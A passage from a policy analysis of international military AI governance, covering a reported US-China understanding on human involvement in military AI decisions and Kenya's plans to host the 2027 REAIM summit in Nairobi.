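China and the United States also discussed military AI directly. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks recorded this agreement. Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails" and gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

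The Chinese wording gives Bessent's account some support, but it concerns AI in general and does not mention military decisions. An oral promise can legally bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Norway was bound by what its foreign minister had told a Danish diplomat about Greenland. In that case, however, the court could read the minister's own written record of what he had said. Nobody outside the room in Shenzhen knows exactly what the two presidents said or whether they meant it as a commitment.

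Even if Bessent's summary is exact, the understanding requires little, because "involved" is as weak a word as "involvement" in paragraph 12. People were involved in the strike on the school in Minab, for example. The understanding is still politically interesting because neither government endorsed the declaration, yet both now appear to accept, at least in conversation, an idea close to paragraph 12. If they want others to rely on it, the obvious next step is to publish an agreed sentence, as the White House did in 2024 after Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

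### The fourth summit in Nairobi

Some participants had expected A Coruña to be the last REAIM summit, according to Just Security. In June 2026, during the week of the Geneva exchanges, Kenya announced that it would host a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027, the first in Africa. Kenya had co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed the A Coruña declaration. By October, its Ministry of Defence was stepping up preparations, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence Steps Up Preparation for REAIM 2027 Summit* (2026).

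Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, said the summit would focus on "practical implementation of responsible AI" through training and expertise, stronger institutions and international cooperation. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) quotes him at length, and he does not mention a new declaration. Without one, Kenya would avoid a difficult negotiation and ministries would have more time to act on the 21 recommendations they already have. However, the summit could not address the omissions on nuclear and autonomous weapons.

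Just Security argues that REAIM's organisers need to decide what it can add if the UN starts its own process, and suggests giving countries of the global south better access to the companies that develop the technology. A UN working group could not easily do this, because Russia and others object to giving companies a larger role there. Better access would also help many African governments, which will mostly buy military AI from abroad and need to know what to ask the seller. Only four African states have endorsed the declaration so far. Kenya could use the summit to find out whether the others object to the text or have had little reason to consider it.
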